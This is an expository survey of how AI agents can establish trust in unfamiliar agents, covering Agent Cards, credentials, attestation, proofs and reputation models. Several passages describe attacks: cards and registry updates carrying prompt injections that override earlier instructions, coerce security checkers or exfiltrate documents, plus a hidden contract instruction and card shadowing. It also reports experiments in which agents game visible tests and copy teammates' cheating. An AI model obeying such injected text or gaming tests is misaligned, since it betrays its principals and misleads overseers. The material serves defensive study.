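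In an open system, the buyer may not know that the agents share a model. Two translation firms with different names, prices and websites may both send their customers' contracts to the same model. If the purchasing agent also runs on that model, it may miss a mistake that both translations share.

### Shared tools

Agents can also come to share a fault after they have been tested. Many agents fetch tools from a registry, a public catalogue of programs and data. Suppose the company has properly tested its purchasing agent, the translation firm has properly tested its translation agent, and both agents use a legal glossary from the same registry. If somebody then publishes an update to the glossary that swaps the meanings of two terms, or that contains a hidden instruction to send each document to an outside address, both agents become faulty.

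The usual measures, such as individual and average failure rates, can miss the risk of many organisations failing at once. Suppose a thousand organisations each have agents that fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten organisations have trouble on a typical day, and their customers can go to one of the others. If the failures all come from a shared tool that goes bad on 1% of days, each organisation has the same long-run failure rate as before, and the average is still ten failures a day. But on the bad days all thousand fail together, and customers have no alternative.

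An organisation can partly protect itself by keeping the version of the tool that it tested, though it then misses security fixes as well as malicious updates. It can't inspect the copies that its partners use. Reid and colleagues describe this problem more generally, as failures arising from interactions "that no single organisation's controls can reach". Wibowo and Polyzos list vetting shared resources as one of the four pillars of a safe open system, which leaves open who should do the vetting.

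There is little direct evidence of how fast bad content would spread through a tool registry, and the closest experiments are about cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

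Unlike a cheating teammate, a poisoned glossary does its damage without anyone choosing to imitate it, so these percentages don't carry over to registries. They are still evidence against the common shortcut of assessing a system by testing each agent alone. Some of Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone but cheated most of the time when working with others, which no number of solo trials would have revealed. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the same difficulty with robot swarms, where engineers can specify each robot in the conventional way but the swarm's performance depends on how the robots interact.

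Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen only an empty record. Similarly, a bad entry deleted from a registry may still influence agents that have already read it, unless their operators also clear it from the agents' memory.

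## How an outsider can check an unfamiliar agent

A certifier can run an agent three thousand times before giving a verdict. The purchasing agent has perhaps a few minutes and no access to the translation firm's computers, so it has to judge from what the translation agent sends, what third parties will confirm, and what it can observe during the work.

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the grounds on which one agent might trust another into six kinds. A claim is the agent's description of itself, a brief is a credential, and a proof is cryptographic evidence that the agent did something or runs particular software. The other three are reputation, stake (money the agent would lose by misbehaving) and constraint (technical limits on what it can do). An agent can give a claim, brief or proof to a stranger, so a buyer with no other information can start with those.

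### Self-descriptions

The directory entry that the purchasing agent found is a claim, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) now gives such claims a common format. Google released A2A in April 2025 so that agents from different firms could find each other and exchange work. An operator using A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its own web domain. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, eight of them compulsory. Some fields are technical, such as the address for sending work, but the name, description and list of skills are free text in which the operator can write anything.

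The purchasing agent downloads the card, checks that the required fields are present, and passes the text to its language model, which decides whether to hire the translation agent. A well-formed card shows that whoever controls the domain published it, but not that the agent has the skills it lists. Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the word "skill" has little fixed meaning. The protocol records a skill as a name, some tags and some examples, so the buyer has to work out whether "legal translation" covers supply contracts. Hu and Rong add that an honest operator can still publish a false card, because a language-model agent may describe abilities that it doesn't have.

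A card can also be used as an attack. Its text goes straight into the buyer's language model, so it can carry a prompt injection before the two agents exchange any messages. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten kinds of manipulation. For instance, a card may tell the reader to ignore its earlier instructions, quote an unsupported accuracy figure, or ask any security checker to return a favourable verdict. It may also list skills that look harmless individually but allow harm in combination. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which a thief copies a respected firm's card and changes only the address for sending work. The purchasing agent would then send the contract to the thief instead of the translator it chose.

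Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for cards on 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones, fewer than one for every 100,000 domains. Two people read them all and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent, and its description included the claim that for such tools "Einstein should be the top recommendation". These results are mildly reassuring, but the market is very young and there is not yet much to steal. The readers also judged only the text, so some of the 282 benign cards may belong to agents that work badly or dishonestly.

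A buyer can have a separate language model, with no tools or memory, read each card first and flag the bad ones. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged 45.7% of the harmless cards, which would shut out nearly half of the honest firms. In a test with attacks planted in real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and flagged 1.7% of the untouched originals. In another test, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 invented malicious or suspicious cards. The nine didn't include the newest models, which may do better. The claims in a card that passes are still unverified.

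### Signing the card

An operator can add a digital signature to its card. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the card's text to produce a number, the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text. If even one character of the text changes, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a fitting signature without the private key.

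The same card can be written with its fields in different orders, so A2A has the signer first put it in a standard form with fixed ordering and spacing. The buyer does the same to the copy it received, fetches the public key identified in the signature, and uses it to check the signature. In Ghumare's example, the key sits on the agent's own domain. A thief who controlled that domain could replace both the card and the key, and the check would still succeed. The signature therefore shows only that the holder of a certain key approved this exact text. Ghumare tells buyers to decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

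A signature should still defeat shadowing, because the thief's altered address no longer matches the original signature. But the thief can delete the signature, and an unsigned card doesn't look suspicious because A2A makes signing optional. For this reason, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, calls A2A's assurance "a baseline rather than a guarantee". It also notes that the protocol doesn't cover the legal relationship between the two organisations. The company would need a contract with the translation firm to settle what the firm owes it if the prices leak.

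### Credentials

A credential is a claim about an agent made by someone other than its operator. Suppose an association of legal translators tests the translation agent and signs a statement, valid until September, that the agent holding a certain public key passed its test on commercial contracts. The association is the issuer, the translation agent is the holder, and the purchasing agent is the verifier. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has adopted a general format for such statements, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard*.

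The purchasing agent checks the association's signature and the dates, then asks the association's revocation service whether the credential has been withdrawn. It must also confirm that the translation agent is the rightful holder, since anyone can copy a file. So it sends the translation agent a random number to sign with the private key that matches the public key in the credential. Hu and Rong list a weak link between credential and key as a vulnerability that impersonators can exploit.

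Credentials can also set out what an agent may do. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a shopping agent that carries an authorisation from a bank. The agent may place orders at one shop but may not open the shop's administration pages. It has a spending limit and may act at most twenty times an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time. The authorisation lasts three months and includes an address for checking whether it has been revoked. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run a service of this kind since March 2026, so Kroehl has a commercial interest in the approach as well as a working system.

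MolTrust's software refuses to proceed if it can't reach the revocation service. This is safer than proceeding anyway, which would give an agent with a revoked credential a good reason to attack the server. But it also means that honest agents can't work when that one server fails.

When every check succeeds, the purchasing agent knows that the association made the statement about this key holder and hasn't withdrawn it, but not that the statement is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims", and leaves each verifier to apply its own rules to the issuer and the contents. Hu and Rong point out that an issuer may be careless, or that somebody may have stolen its key or taken control of the organisation. The verdict may also be too coarse, since a pass on commercial contracts doesn't show whether the agent keeps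 information confidential. But a language model can't make up a valid credential the way it can make up a skill, and the buyer knows whom to complain to.

A credential also has to cover what the outsider needs to know. The certificate behind an ordinary secure web connection ties a key to a domain name. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this doesn't show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised the firm to deploy it. It proposes an identity card with separately signed parts for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs. A thief who broke into the translation firm's servers could still misuse the firm's own identity, but couldn't pass off their own software as a reputable developer's product.

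Each skill would also be a credential, tied to one agent so that no other agent could present it. This only helps if the issuers examine what they sign. Zou and colleagues cite a Cisco analysis in which 26% of the agent skills studied had security vulnerabilities, and a distributor's signature on any of those skills would still be valid.

The purchasing agent may never have heard of the association of legal translators either. One solution is a hierarchy of directories, modelled on the system that turns web names into network addresses. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a central root approves registries and the registries enrol agents. A registry first checks the applicant, for instance by confirming that it controls its domain, then adds the registry's ending to the applicant's name, so that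 abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. If the root finds that a registry is malicious, it notifies the search services, which stop listing that registry's agents.

Buyers in this system can choose among three levels of verification. The basic level checks the agent's certificates. The next adds a public log of registrations that nobody can alter undetected, and the highest also compares the certificate's key with signed records for the domain. All three check only identity, so a translation firm that sells its customers' price information could pass the highest level as easily as an honest firm.

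### Signed messages and logs

Hu and Rong treat signatures on an agent's actions as a simple form of proof. Such signatures use a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with that hash. The translation agent might sign its translation together with the hash of the original contract. If a clause in the translation later turns out to be wrong, the firm can't deny that its agent delivered this translation of this document.

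The same method protects a log. Each entry e gets a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), and so on.

If the firm later rewrites e₁, h₁ and every hash after it will change, so a buyer that kept a copy of h₃ will notice. In the design by Zou and colleagues, the operating system signs the entries with a key that the agent can't reach, so a hijacked agent can't forge its own history.

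A log like this shows that nobody has altered the entries since the buyer received the hash, but the entries may be incomplete. Hu and Rong warn that an operator may log only what makes it look good. In MolTrust, both agents sign the records of their dealings, so neither can rewrite the shared history alone. But if the translation firm secretly copies the contract to another disk, no second party is involved who could sign a record of it.

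A signature also does not make the content correct. Hu and Rong discuss the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed "mandate" shows what purchase a customer has authorised. If the purchasing agent misreads a price and prepares the wrong order, the mandate will contain that wrong order even though its signature is valid.

### Remote attestation

The translation firm can state in a signed card that it runs version 4.2 of a certain program, and then run something else. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that suspicions of this kind of switch are not uncommon. In remote attestation, the statement about the software comes from the computer's hardware instead of the firm.

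The main standard is IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the body that develops the internet's technical rules. Its examples include a hospital system that won't send patient records to a machine unless it knows the machine to be in a good state. For the translation agent, the exchange could go like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends a random number as a challenge, so that the firm can't answer with an old report.
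2. The firm's computer loads the translation program into a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware calculates the program's hash. This is the measurement.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and a new public key whose private half stays inside the protected area.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, confirms the challenge, and compares the measurement with an expected value.
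5. If everything fits, the purchasing agent encrypts the contract with the new public key, so that only the program inside the protected area can read it.

Without the last step, the firm could obtain a good report from one machine and read the contract on another.

Someone has to supply the expected value. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*, think it unrealistic for every buyer to assess such reports, so they assign the job to a specialist verifier. The verifier needs reference values from manufacturers, distributors or device owners. If the translation firm supplies the value itself, a match shows only that the firm runs the program it chose to run. A match is much more useful if the association of legal translators has examined a program and published its hash with the result of the examination. The credential then applies to a particular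 program, and the attestation shows that the firm is running it.

Attestation can also give a buyer evidence of confidentiality, which the translation itself cannot. The protected area can hide the contract even from the firm's own staff. If an auditor has confirmed that the program returns the translation and sends no other data anywhere, the buyer has good reason to believe that no copy remains. This gives a firm that deletes its customers' documents a way to show that it does.

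But the measurement may not cover an agent's instructions. Many agents load them after the program starts, so the firm could tell the model to favour suppliers without changing the hash. Other agents send their text to a model on another company's servers, which takes the contract out of the protected area. Hu and Rong also mention tampering with the hardware before delivery and side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that leak secrets from a chip.

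### Zero-knowledge proofs

A firm may want to prove to buyers that it used the certified model without revealing the model, its most valuable property, or asking them to rely on a chip. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a computation was correct, and checking one can take far less work than repeating the computation.

A simple case shows how that is possible. Suppose the firm says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and that each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating this the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The buyer can instead wait until it has received C, choose a random column r of zeros and ones, and check whether

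A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about three million. If C is wrong, a random r exposes the error at least half the time. Twenty random columns would all miss it with a probability below one in a million. Language models consist largely of such multiplications, though a proof for a whole model is much more complicated.

The buyer in this example sees all the numbers, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide them. The firm first sends a commitment, a sealed record of the numbers that it can't change, and then answers random questions about how the sealed numbers relate to each other. The answers would almost certainly be inconsistent if the firm had cheated, but they don't reveal the numbers. In practice, the firm derives the questions from a hash of its commitment, so it can send the whole proof in one message. Allen and colleagues caution that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call proofs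 "zero-knowledge" when they are merely short and conceal nothing.

The translation firm could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model when the association tests the model. With each translation, the firm would prove that the committed model produced this output from this contract. The buyer would know that the firm hadn't substituted a cheaper model, but not whether the translation was right, since a poor model run correctly still produces a poor translation. The proof would also cover only that computation, so the firm could still have copied the contract.

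Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for outside data. A trusted computer can show that a program took its weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Likewise, the translation agent could prove that it took a definition from a well-known legal glossary even if the glossary was wrong.

### What the checks cost

Several projects published measurements in 2026. *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools that agents can use, puts signed cards on tool servers, and its timings give a rough idea of how much time signatures add.

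| Operation | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Signing 22 cards | Under 50 milliseconds in total | *Cartograph* |
| Verifying one signed card | Under 1 millisecond | *Cartograph* |
| Registering an agent in a directory | 58 milliseconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Finding an agent through the directory | 25 milliseconds on average | Zhang and colleagues |
| Screening a card's text with a language model | 1.1 to 16.9 seconds on average, depending on the model | Guirao Aguilera and colleagues |

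The projects used different machines, so only large differences between their times are meaningful. Judging the purpose of a card's text takes at least a thousand times as long as checking who signed it. The slowest model takes 17 seconds to screen a card, which hardly matters before a job that takes an hour. But an agent that used it to screen a thousand candidates one at a time would need almost five hours.

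Proofs of computation are among the most demanding checks. Hu and Rong note that expressing a task in provable form takes work, that each proof takes time to generate, and that an attacker could overload a buyer by sending it proofs to check. They recommend such proofs for a few high-impact steps. The company might ask for attestation before it sends the draft prices, but accept a signed card for a translation of the canteen menu.

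### Identity and code are not conduct

None of this evidence shows directly that the translation agent will act well. As Hu and Rong write, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". An agent with a harmful policy can correctly prove that it followed that policy exactly. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) favour shared public ledgers as a basis for trust between agents, but they accept that while a ledger can preserve credentials and records, it can't show whether a model's reasoning is correct or its use of a tool safe.

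If the purchasing agent knows exactly which short program will handle its file, and a competent person has read that program, the agent can predict much of what the program will do. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. Attesting to those numbers identifies the model precisely but doesn't show what it will do with an unusual contract.

Identifying the model is still useful because it connects the agent to existing evidence. A record of 3,000 clean test jobs is irrelevant if the firm is running a different model, and attestation can rule that out. Knowing the operator's identity doesn't by itself make a leak less likely, but it gives the company somebody to sue, and an operator who knows this has a reason to be careful. Proof of either identity is only as useful as the tests or courts it relies on.

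### Thompson's compiler

The checks also depend on tools that somebody has to trust. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that these include the compiler, which can insert malicious code that doesn't appear in a program's source.

A compiler is a program that turns source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the machine runs. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would notice the change. So the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker compiles this source code once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but whenever anyone uses the installed compiler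 to build a new one from the clean source, the new compiler will contain both changes.

An executable can contain something that its source code lacks. In a harmless example from Thompson, programmers first had to write in the C compiler's source code that the vertical tab character has the number 11. After compiling that version, they could replace the number in the source code with the symbol for a vertical tab, because the existing compiler already translated that symbol into 11. The number no longer appeared in the source code, but each new compiler executable still contained it.

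Suppose the translation firm publishes the source code of its harness. An auditor confirms that the code deletes every file, then compiles it and publishes the hash of the result. The firm's hardware reports the same hash. If the auditor's compiler inserts code that copies each file, every check succeeds and the contract still leaks. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who run untrusted code. He added that he could have tampered with a lower-level tool instead, or even the processor's microcode, where malicious code would be harder still to find.

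Wheeler (2009) answered part of this argument in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler came from compiling its source code with an earlier copy of itself. The investigator compiles the same source code with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting executable will contain different bits from the suspect one, since the two compilers generate code differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies. The investigator then uses it to compile the source code again. Compilers that behave identically should produce identical output, so this second executable should match the suspect one exactly. If the suspect compiler contains a trap that isn't in the source code, the two won't match.

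Wheeler proved formally that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC (a large compiler widely used in industry) and a small one containing a deliberate trap. One assumption is that the second compiler doesn't share the trap. To defeat the method, an attacker must therefore corrupt two unrelated compilers instead of one, which is considerably harder. But the investigator still has to trust the second compiler, and the computer it runs on, without proof that they are sound.

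Every chain of checks ends in something the outsider has to accept without checking. The signature on the agent's card depends on whoever controls the web domain. The credential depends on its issuer, and perhaps on the root that approved the registry. Attestation depends on the chip manufacturer, and a zero-knowledge proof depends on unproven mathematical assumptions and on the program that checks it. Adding another check to any of these chains also adds another thing to accept.

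Some chains are stronger than others. The company already runs its business on chips from the same few manufacturers, so it takes on little new risk by accepting a manufacturer's signature. It would take on much more by trusting an association it found this morning through the translation firm's own website. A buyer can also ask for two chains that end with different parties, as Wheeler did with compilers. Thompson wondered whether it might be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

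### Comparing conduct with declared behaviour

A buyer can keep checking an agent after it starts work, because some of what it does is then visible. In Buhnova's example, one drone checks a second drone's flight against that drone's digital twin. Checking beforehand is especially hard in this case. The purchasing agent can try out a translator on a harmless document, but a drone can't find out by experiment whether another drone will fly into it.

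Before the two drones pass each other, the first can simulate the flight that the twin describes and look for harmful actions, such as a sudden turn across its path. If the first drone later reports that the other deviated from this flight, the authority that governs the airspace can lower the offender's reputation. Buhnova suggests that it could also watch the offender more closely, and restrict its operation if its reputation falls far enough.

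The first drone has to decide how large a deviation should trigger an alarm. Suppose its position readings have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, and it sets the limit at three metres. An innocent drone then triggers a false alarm on only 0.27% of readings. But at ten readings a second, the chance of at least one false alarm in a minute is about 80% if the errors are independent. If the first drone raises the limit to five metres, false alarms almost disappear, but a malicious drone can drift nearly five metres off course without being reported. Requiring several large deviations in a row would be a better rule, though it delays the alarm, and drones on a collision course may not have time to wait.

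The translation agent could also declare its intended behaviour, for example that it will open one file, consult one glossary, contact no other address, and return one document within the hour. The purchasing agent can check the delivery time and the document, and watch for requests that don't belong to the job. If the translation agent asks for access to the company's supplier database, it is departing from its declared behaviour, like a drone leaving its course.

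The comparison doesn't work for actions the buyer can't see. Unlike drones, which fly in the open, the translation agent works on its operator's computers. The firm could show the buyer more of what the agent does by providing a log signed inside an attested protected area. Without something like that, monitoring gives a buyer evidence about accuracy and punctuality but hardly any about confidentiality.

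### Why evidence expires

Sound evidence about an agent can become worthless within a week. The most common reason is probably a software update. Suppose the translation firm changes its agent about once every thirty days, at random moments. The exponential formula for failures then gives a probability of exp(−1/30), or 97%, that the certified version is still running after one day, and exp(−3), or 5%, after ninety days. An unrevoked three-month credential would therefore almost certainly describe a version that is no longer running by the credential's last day.

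Attestation detects an update at once because the measurement changes, but it can't distinguish a repair from a new fault. A buyer that accepts only the old measurement will reject a firm that has just fixed a security hole and accept one that hasn't fixed it. Buhnova discusses the same problem in cars, which increasingly download new software while in use. Updates pass through many checks, but an insider at the manufacturer could still hide a malicious function in one. Buhnova proposes that the car simulate the update with a digital twin and gain experience with it before letting it control critical driving functions. The translation firm could similarly run a new version beside the old one for a while and compare their translations. This would catch a drop in quality but not a malicious function set to activate at a later date.

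The text an agent reads can also change its behaviour, without any update. The supplier might have hidden an instruction in the supply contract telling the translation agent to soften the clause on price increases. If the agent obeys, its code is unchanged, its hardware still reports the expected measurement, and the association has no reason to revoke anything. Hu and Rong point out that even an agent with an excellent record can be manipulated in this way. A certificate of resistance to prompt injection would help somewhat, but it could only cover attacks the certifier had thought of.

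An agent or its operator may also have had another aim from the start. Buhnova describes a convoy of self-driving vehicles that follow each other closely to save fuel, using software that each vehicle downloads at the entrance to the motorway. An insider could have planted a command in that software that makes one vehicle brake suddenly in the middle of the convoy, and all earlier trips would have gone well. Recent language models often recognise when somebody is testing them, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they behave at other times.

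Hu and Rong conclude that trust in an agent shouldn't simply accumulate. They advise reassessing the agent from scratch after new model weights, a change of owner or a security incident, and putting it on probation after a major update. A change of owner is easy to overlook because the code, keys and credentials may all stay the same. If a competitor of the company buys the translation firm, every technical check gives the same result as before, but the firm has a new reason to read the contracts.

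Hu and Rong also recommend auditing a random sample of an agent's output. The company could have a human translator check a few clauses from each contract, chosen after delivery so that neither the agent nor its operator knows in advance which ones will be checked. The agent can't recognise these clauses as a test, because they come from real work. The audit measures only accuracy, so it would not detect leaks, and a translation firm that leaks contracts has every reason to translate them well.

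## Forming a belief from experience and other agents' reports

Suppose the company has given the translation agent ten small jobs and paid a human translator to check the results. Eight translations were good and two were bad. The purchasing agent now needs to estimate how likely the eleventh is to be good. A computational trust model is a rule that turns a record like this into a number a program can use.

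In a 1994 doctoral thesis, Stephen Marsh proposed an early and influential rule for calculating trust. Marsh's agents had a basic level of trust in everyone, a general level of trust in each partner, and a situational level of trust in that partner for a particular task. An agent calculated situational trust by multiplying its general trust in the partner by the usefulness and importance of the task. Situational trust is an awkward measure of belief because it can rise when the agent has more to gain, even if the agent has learned nothing new about the partner. Designers also had to decide how much a partner's good or bad performance should change general trust.

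Later models calculate the number from the record. Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish between direct experience, which comes from an agent's own dealings with a partner, and reputation, which comes from what other agents say about theirs. Direct experience is usually better evidence because the agent knows what the jobs were and who judged them, but an agent has none with a stranger.

### The beta estimate

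Let x be the unknown probability that the translation agent does a job well. Before the first job, the purchasing agent treats every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. If the jobs are independent, the probability of r good and s bad outcomes in a given order is xʳ(1 − x)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the purchasing agent's belief about x after seeing those outcomes is proportional to this expression, so it is a beta distribution.

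The expected reliability is the average of x over this curve:

∫ x · xʳ(1 − x)ˢ dx ÷ ∫ xʳ(1 − x)ˢ dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ over that range is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The top integral is therefore (r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!, and the bottom one is r! s! / (r + s + 1)!. Dividing the first by the second leaves

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

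An agent with eight good jobs and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. An agent with eighty good and twenty bad scores 81/102, or about 0.79. Both have 80% good jobs, but the formula pulls scores based on fewer jobs closer to one half. An agent whose only job was good scores 2/3 rather than 1.

The longer record also leaves much less uncertainty. There is a 95% probability that x lies between about 0.48 and 0.94 after ten jobs, and between about 0.71 and 0.87 after a hundred. A company that needs at least 70% reliability could be fairly confident in the second agent but not in the first.

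### Recording uncertainty separately

A single trust estimate doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (Wang, Hang and Singh, 2011) compares an agent with one good outcome in two dealings to an agent with a hundred in two hundred. The estimate is 0.5 for both, but only the second agent has a long enough record to show that it is mediocre.

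Audun Jøsang's subjective logic therefore uses three numbers, which always add up to 1:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.79 |

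The expected reliability is the belief plus the uncertainty multiplied by the base rate, which is the reliability the trustor would expect of an agent it knew nothing about. A base rate of one half gives the beta estimate. If the purchasing agent knows that unfamiliar translators do only a fifth of their jobs well, it can use 0.2 instead. A stranger then starts at 0.2, while the agent with eight good jobs and two bad ones falls only to 0.70, because its estimate depends less on the base rate.

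The agents in the first two rows have the same expected reliability, but the purchasing agent should treat them differently. It would learn a lot from a cheap trial job with the newcomer and much less from one with the agent that has already failed half its jobs.

Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on the number of jobs, so it is the same for five good and five bad outcomes as for eight good and two bad. Wang and colleagues use a measure of certainty that also falls when the outcomes conflict. Their measure is half the area between the beta curve and the flat line that represents complete ignorance. One bad outcome gives a certainty of 0.25, and a hundred give 0.99. Their measure follows the shape of the curve more closely, but a designer can work out Jøsang's by hand.

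### Reports from witnesses

Now suppose the purchasing agent has never used the translation agent, but a restaurant's agent reports eight good jobs and two bad ones. The report is weaker evidence than direct experience because the witness may be careless or dishonest. In subjective logic, the purchasing agent multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by its belief in the witness, and counts the rest as uncertainty.

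If the purchasing agent's belief in the witness is also 0.667, the report's belief falls from 0.667 to 0.444, its disbelief falls from 0.167 to 0.111, and its uncertainty rises to 0.444. Distrust of the witness therefore makes the agent less certain about the translator but doesn't count as evidence against the translator. This is sensible, since praise from a known liar doesn't show that a translator is bad.

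The trustor also needs a basis for its opinion of the witness. Wang and colleagues treat each report as a service that can turn out well or badly. Once the purchasing agent has used the translator, it compares the outcome with the report and adds the result to the witness's record. The comparison counts for more the more certain the witness claimed to be. Suppose a translator does ten good jobs after one witness has reported a single bad job and another has reported a hundred bad jobs. Both reports were misleading, but the first counts against its witness with a weight of 0.25 and the second with a weight of 0.99.

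TRAVOS, which Teacy, Patel and colleagues published in 2006, asks a narrower question: what happened on earlier occasions when this witness said something similar? The purchasing agent would proceed as follows:

1. It calculates the beta estimate from the witness's report, which is 0.75 for eight good jobs and two bad.
2. It finds the witness's earlier reports in the same band, say 0.6 to 0.8, and counts how its own dealings with those agents went.
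3. It draws the beta curve for those outcomes. The share of the curve that lies inside the band is the weight of the witness's report.
4. It moves the report's mean and spread towards those of the uniform prior. A weight of 1 leaves the report unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes it.
5. It converts the adjusted report back into counts and adds them to its own.

Suppose the purchasing agent has had ten dealings after similar reports from this witness, and only four went well. The weight is then about 0.10, and the ten jobs in the new report count for less than half a job of direct experience. Even if eight had gone well, the weight would be only about 0.50 and the report would count for 2.6 jobs, because ten dealings are too few to establish that a witness is accurate.

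Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in simulations with accurate, noisy and lying witnesses. They compared it with a filtered version of the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail had built on the beta estimate in 2002. TRAVOS coped better with large numbers of liars because the filter, which drops reports far from the general opinion, fails when that opinion is false. But TRAVOS needs a history with each witness, which a buyer new to a market doesn't have.

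### Combining sources and forgetting old ones

If several reports are independent, the trustor can add their discounted counts. Suppose instead that three witnesses all repeat the experience of one customer who had eight good jobs and two bad. A purchasing agent that fully trusts the witnesses and adds their reports will count 24 good jobs and six bad. Its estimate rises only from 0.75 to 0.78, but its uncertainty falls from 0.167 to 0.063, as if it had evidence from 20 more jobs.

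FIRE (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) combines four kinds of evidence so that an agent can usually find at least one: direct experience, reports from witnesses, rules about roles (for example, that agents with the same owner tend to cooperate), and references that the agent being judged has collected from past partners. References suit a newcomer to the market because it doesn't have to search for witnesses, though the agent being judged will show only its best ones. FIRE takes a weighted average of the sources, based on each source's general importance and the reliability of its current evidence, so many consistent ratings count for more than a few scattered ones.

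In simulated markets, buyers using FIRE chose better partners than buyers using the models Huynh and colleagues compared it with. Buyers using FIRE also adjusted when the population of sellers changed. But the original version of FIRE assumed that agents report honestly.

FIRE also gives recent ratings more weight than old ones. The faster a model discounts old ratings, the sooner it can detect that an agent has got worse, but the less evidence it has to work from. If it discounts them slowly, much of its evidence may describe software that the firm has since replaced. Wang and colleagues' method adjusts the rate automatically, giving an agent's past behaviour less weight when it has been a poor predictor of present behaviour. They tested it on simulated agents with changing behaviour and on ratings from Amazon's marketplace.

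*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a public service in which AI agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn uses the beta estimate but discounts old evidence quickly, halving the weight of all evidence every three days. If nobody rated the translation agent for a month, its record of 80 good and 20 bad jobs would shrink to the equivalent of about a tenth of a job. Cairn reports a confidence level with each score and pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5, so a single worst-possible rating lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458.

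In Chard and colleagues' simulations, the scores of error-prone agents ended up within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. When buyers picked partners at random, the service caught nearly all the agents that always gave wrong answers. It almost completely failed to identify them (an F1 score of 0.07, where 1 is perfect) when buyers refused to deal with agents whose scores were below 0.5. Once everyone avoids an agent, nobody produces new evidence about it and the old evidence fades. If evidence fades quickly, some buyers therefore need to keep trying agents with poor scores.

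### Spreading trust through a network

A buyer can also use the opinions of witnesses' witnesses, and so on through the whole network. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where people often received fakes when they downloaded files from strangers' computers. Each participant, called a peer, rates every other peer by subtracting the number of bad downloads it got from that peer from the number of good ones, and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides each result by the total so its opinions add up to 1. For example, a peer with results of 6, 2 and −3 for three others gives them shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

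EigenTrust then calculates one overall score per peer by repeating an update:

t(k + 1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p.

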